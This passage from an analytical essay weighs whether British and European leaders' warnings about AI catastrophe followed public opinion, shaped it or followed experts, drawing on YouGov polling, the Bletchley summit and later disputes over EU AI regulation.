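| 31 May to 1 June 2023 | | 17% chose AI from the list |
| September and October 2023 | Von der Leyen and Sunak quoted the statement | |
| Early November 2023 | Bletchley summit | 18% thought first of humanity's survival |

If leaders were responding to public fear, polls should show that it was already high or rising when they began to speak. It was neither in 2021, when the UK government published its *National AI Strategy*. In it, ministers promised "to take seriously the possibility of AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental tasks. They wrote that concern about systems at odds with human aims was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field", but they still focused first on the effects of existing AI.

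Voters can't have been pressing leaders very hard about AI catastrophe. In January 2022, YouGov asked whether human extinction was more likely to come from technology, such as AI or nuclear weapons, or from an environmental cause, such as climate change or an asteroid. Only 27% said technology, while 51% said the environment.

Public pressure is harder to rule out in 2023, because the British series has no reading between early 2022 and the end of May. Fear may have risen before Sunak met the companies. In the United States, the share who named AI in answer to the Existential Risk Observatory's open question was already rising before the extinction statement. British ministers might have noticed a similar change from letters they received or private polling. But by 24 May they had put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, which suggests they didn't wait for polls before acting.

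The idea that leaders followed public opinion doesn't fit the continent well either. In October 2023 Germans were the least likely of nine publics surveyed to agree that extinction from AI should be a global priority, yet Germany joined the Bletchley declaration three weeks later. In 2026 a majority of the French saw a real risk of AI destroying humanity, although their president had not mentioned that risk in his speech in Paris the year before.

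A weaker version of the account is more believable. Support for a government contingency plan against AI was already rising between 2016 and 2022, so Sunak could reasonably expect voters to approve of some preparation, though that doesn't mean they were demanding it.

### Did leaders and the media frighten people?

If the warnings drove public fear, it should rise after them and again after each new burst. The timing of YouGov's 2023 list poll fits the first part of this prediction. Field records in *Likelihood of various human extinction events* that the poll ran from 31 May to 1 June, so the interviews began the day after the extinction statement made headlines. Some of the 2,076 respondents had probably just read about it.

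The same timing makes it hard to attribute the rise to Sunak, whose response to the statement was only a day old. Scientists' warnings and journalists' coverage of them are a more likely cause, though they may not explain the whole rise. If YouGov asked its "first thought" question before 30 May, about one in six Britons already connected AI with human survival before the statement appeared. The March call for a pause, ChatGPT and decades of films could all have contributed.

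The autumn of 2023 was a better test of whether leaders can frighten the public, because Sunak gave a major speech about AI's dangers and then hosted a summit on them. The share who thought first of human survival went from 17% to 18%. If both polls had about 2,000 respondents, a rise of two and a half points or more would probably have shown up. There may have been a smaller effect, or one on the list question, which YouGov didn't repeat at the time. But there's no sign that the British government made the public much more afraid.

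Internet searches suggest the same thing. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out, and that the Bletchley summit had little effect on them. Searches measure curiosity more than fear, and there were few of them even at the peak, so this is only modest support.

Sunak said he wanted to reassure people, and he doesn't seem to have managed that either. In spring 2023, YouGov found that 68% of Britons had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In the week of the summit, its polling found that 14% were confident that current and future British governments could do so. Conservative voters (17%) were hardly more confident than Labour voters (13%), even though a Conservative prime minister was hosting the summit. More people were also pessimistic about AI's impact (35%)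 than optimistic (16%).

### Were leaders listening to experts instead?

If leaders were following experts, we would expect them to repeat what experts say, and public opinion to move little in response. Both are roughly true of 2023. In his October speech, Sunak said that leaders had a responsibility to act because so many of the biggest AI developers were themselves warning of the dangers. Matt Clifford, who advised him on the taskforce, had warned in June that AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans" within two years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was also a government adviser and had signed the extinction statement.

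Expert influence also explains why von der Leyen and Sunak quoted the same sentence to different publics. Most of the British public wasn't following the issues closely, judging by how few people said they understood them that November.

This looks like the best of the three accounts, but it has problems. Politicians would rather cite scientists' warnings than polls, so Sunak's stated reason is weak evidence. Many of the experts also ran companies that would be subject to whatever rules governments chose. And experts' warnings reached everyone, so they don't explain why Britain built a summit around them while von der Leyen gave them a few lines.

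National ambition probably explains more of that difference. Sunak told the Royal Society that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment, and he wanted Britain to host a global AI regulator. McGrath reports that Sunak's government thought leaving the EU gave it more freedom to act quickly. The EU was already working on an AI law, which von der Leyen had promised in 2019, before ChatGPT, and she presented it as the answer to the new warnings. This explanation doesn't depend on Britons having been more afraid of AI than other Europeans.

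### The missing continental series

Even if the dates had fitted one account perfectly, British polls alone couldn't show that leaders had influenced the public or that the public had influenced leaders. Between January 2022 and June 2023, ChatGPT was released, the call for a pause and the extinction statement were published, and many news stories about AI appeared. The polls measure only the total change in opinion over that period, so they can't separate the effects of these events or show what Britons would have thought if Sunak had said nothing about AI catastrophe.

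A continental series would help by showing how much opinion changed without him. The calculation is simple:

effect of something specific to Britain ≈ (British figure after − British figure before) − (French figure after − French figure before)

The British share who chose AI rose by ten points, from 7% to 17%. If the French share had risen from 6% to 16% over the same period, the British government would seem to have had no additional effect. If it had risen only to 9%, seven points of the British rise would need an explanation specific to Britain. With 1,000 French respondents each time, a difference of less than about three points between the two countries' rises could easily be due to chance.

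But there are no French figures to put into the formula. YouGov's list has British results for 2016, 2022 and 2023, while its continental results come from August 2025. The October 2023 survey that the British government commissioned covered France, Germany and Italy, but one survey can't show whether opinion changed. The Dutch figure of 11% on an open question has the same limitation.

The United States has the longest series on the open question, and the share of Americans naming AI doubled between April 2023 and December 2025. Americans evidently thought of AI without prompting from a British prime minister. But they read many of the same warnings as Britons, in the same language, so American data are a poor substitute for data from France or Poland.

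A good series of French polls could show that opinion changed in Britain but not in France. Even then, newspapers or campaigners might have caused the change rather than ministers. To identify the cause, a pollster would have to interview the same people before and after a speech and ask what they had heard about it.

### Does low salience leave policy to elites?

Trippenbach and colleagues say leaders can talk about AI without following the public because politicians respond to voters mainly on issues that voters rank as important. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, people ranked the use of AI as less of a problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. On low-priority issues like this, they argue, politicians, officials and lobbyists largely decide what happens.

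The British case fits quite well with the idea that leaders have more freedom on issues of low public salience. Sunak could make AI catastrophe a national priority without much public demand, and his successors could change the emphasis without angering many voters. But low salience doesn't determine how leaders use that freedom. The issue had low salience in Britain both when the government held a summit on extreme risks in 2023 and when it pushed for growth in 2025.

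The paper favours more public pressure on politicians but doubts that talking about extinction will produce it. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. It acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI.

An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each asking which of four randomly selected messages was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction did worst.

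The method stops respondents from calling everything important but, like YouGov's list, it only produces a ranking. People may have found the extinction messages moving and the jobs messages more so. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average, and the wording of the extinction messages could have lowered that theme's average too.

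The extinction message came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract says it did worst "across all demographics". Everyone in the test was American, so the results can't show whether a message about extinction would work better in Britain than in France.

The Seismic Foundation is a campaigning organisation, and the paper recommends the kind of campaign the foundation wants to run, about jobs and children, which is a reason to be careful with its conclusions. But the authors take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish to find that people are unmoved by it.

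The evidence against their claim that concern about extinction hasn't clearly grown is stronger. Concern rose on the American open question, and it grew among American liberals on YouGov's direct question. AI may also no longer be low on the public's list of worries. In Public First's 2026 survey, AI development ranked above immigration among people's top concerns. Social Europe's article on Mandate's survey still calls AI "low-salience but high-intensity", meaning that few people vote on it but those who care about it care a lot. If more people come to care, leaders will have less freedom than they had in 2023.

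### Looser rules than the public wants

Leaders have not followed public opinion closely on regulation. In late 2025, majorities in all seven EU countries that YouGov surveyed put effective regulation ahead of faster development, and only 11% to 20% preferred free development. YouGov contrasted this with the mood among leaders at the Paris summit, which it summed up as "regulation out, investment in".

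The leaders didn't change their positions when the poll came out. On 18 November 2025 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for "radical simplification" of European rules, according to the news outlet Science|Business. A week later Macron named simplification as one of his three priorities for Europe. That month the European Commission also proposed delaying much of the AI Act.

The gap between leaders and the public was real, but probably smaller than it looks. Macron's best-known line from Paris, on the need to "synchronize with the rest of the world", came in a passage about slow permits, clinical trials and AI. Someone who wants effective rules could also want shorter forms and faster decisions. YouGov asked people to choose between regulation and free development, and didn't ask about simplifying the rules while keeping their protections. Critics doubted that the protections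 would survive. Gulf Times quoted Brian Chen of Data & Society, an American non-profit, who feared that pressure from the United States and elsewhere would weaken the AI Act.

Britain had a similar gap. Sunak warned of catastrophe but wouldn't rush to legislate. Labour promised a bill on the most powerful models but hadn't introduced it when 78% of Britons told YouGov that regulation should come first. The Social Europe article says the real divide is between publics who want rules and "institutions that have yet to turn this demand into policy". That describes Britain better than the EU, which had passed a major law and was arguing about how much of it to delay.
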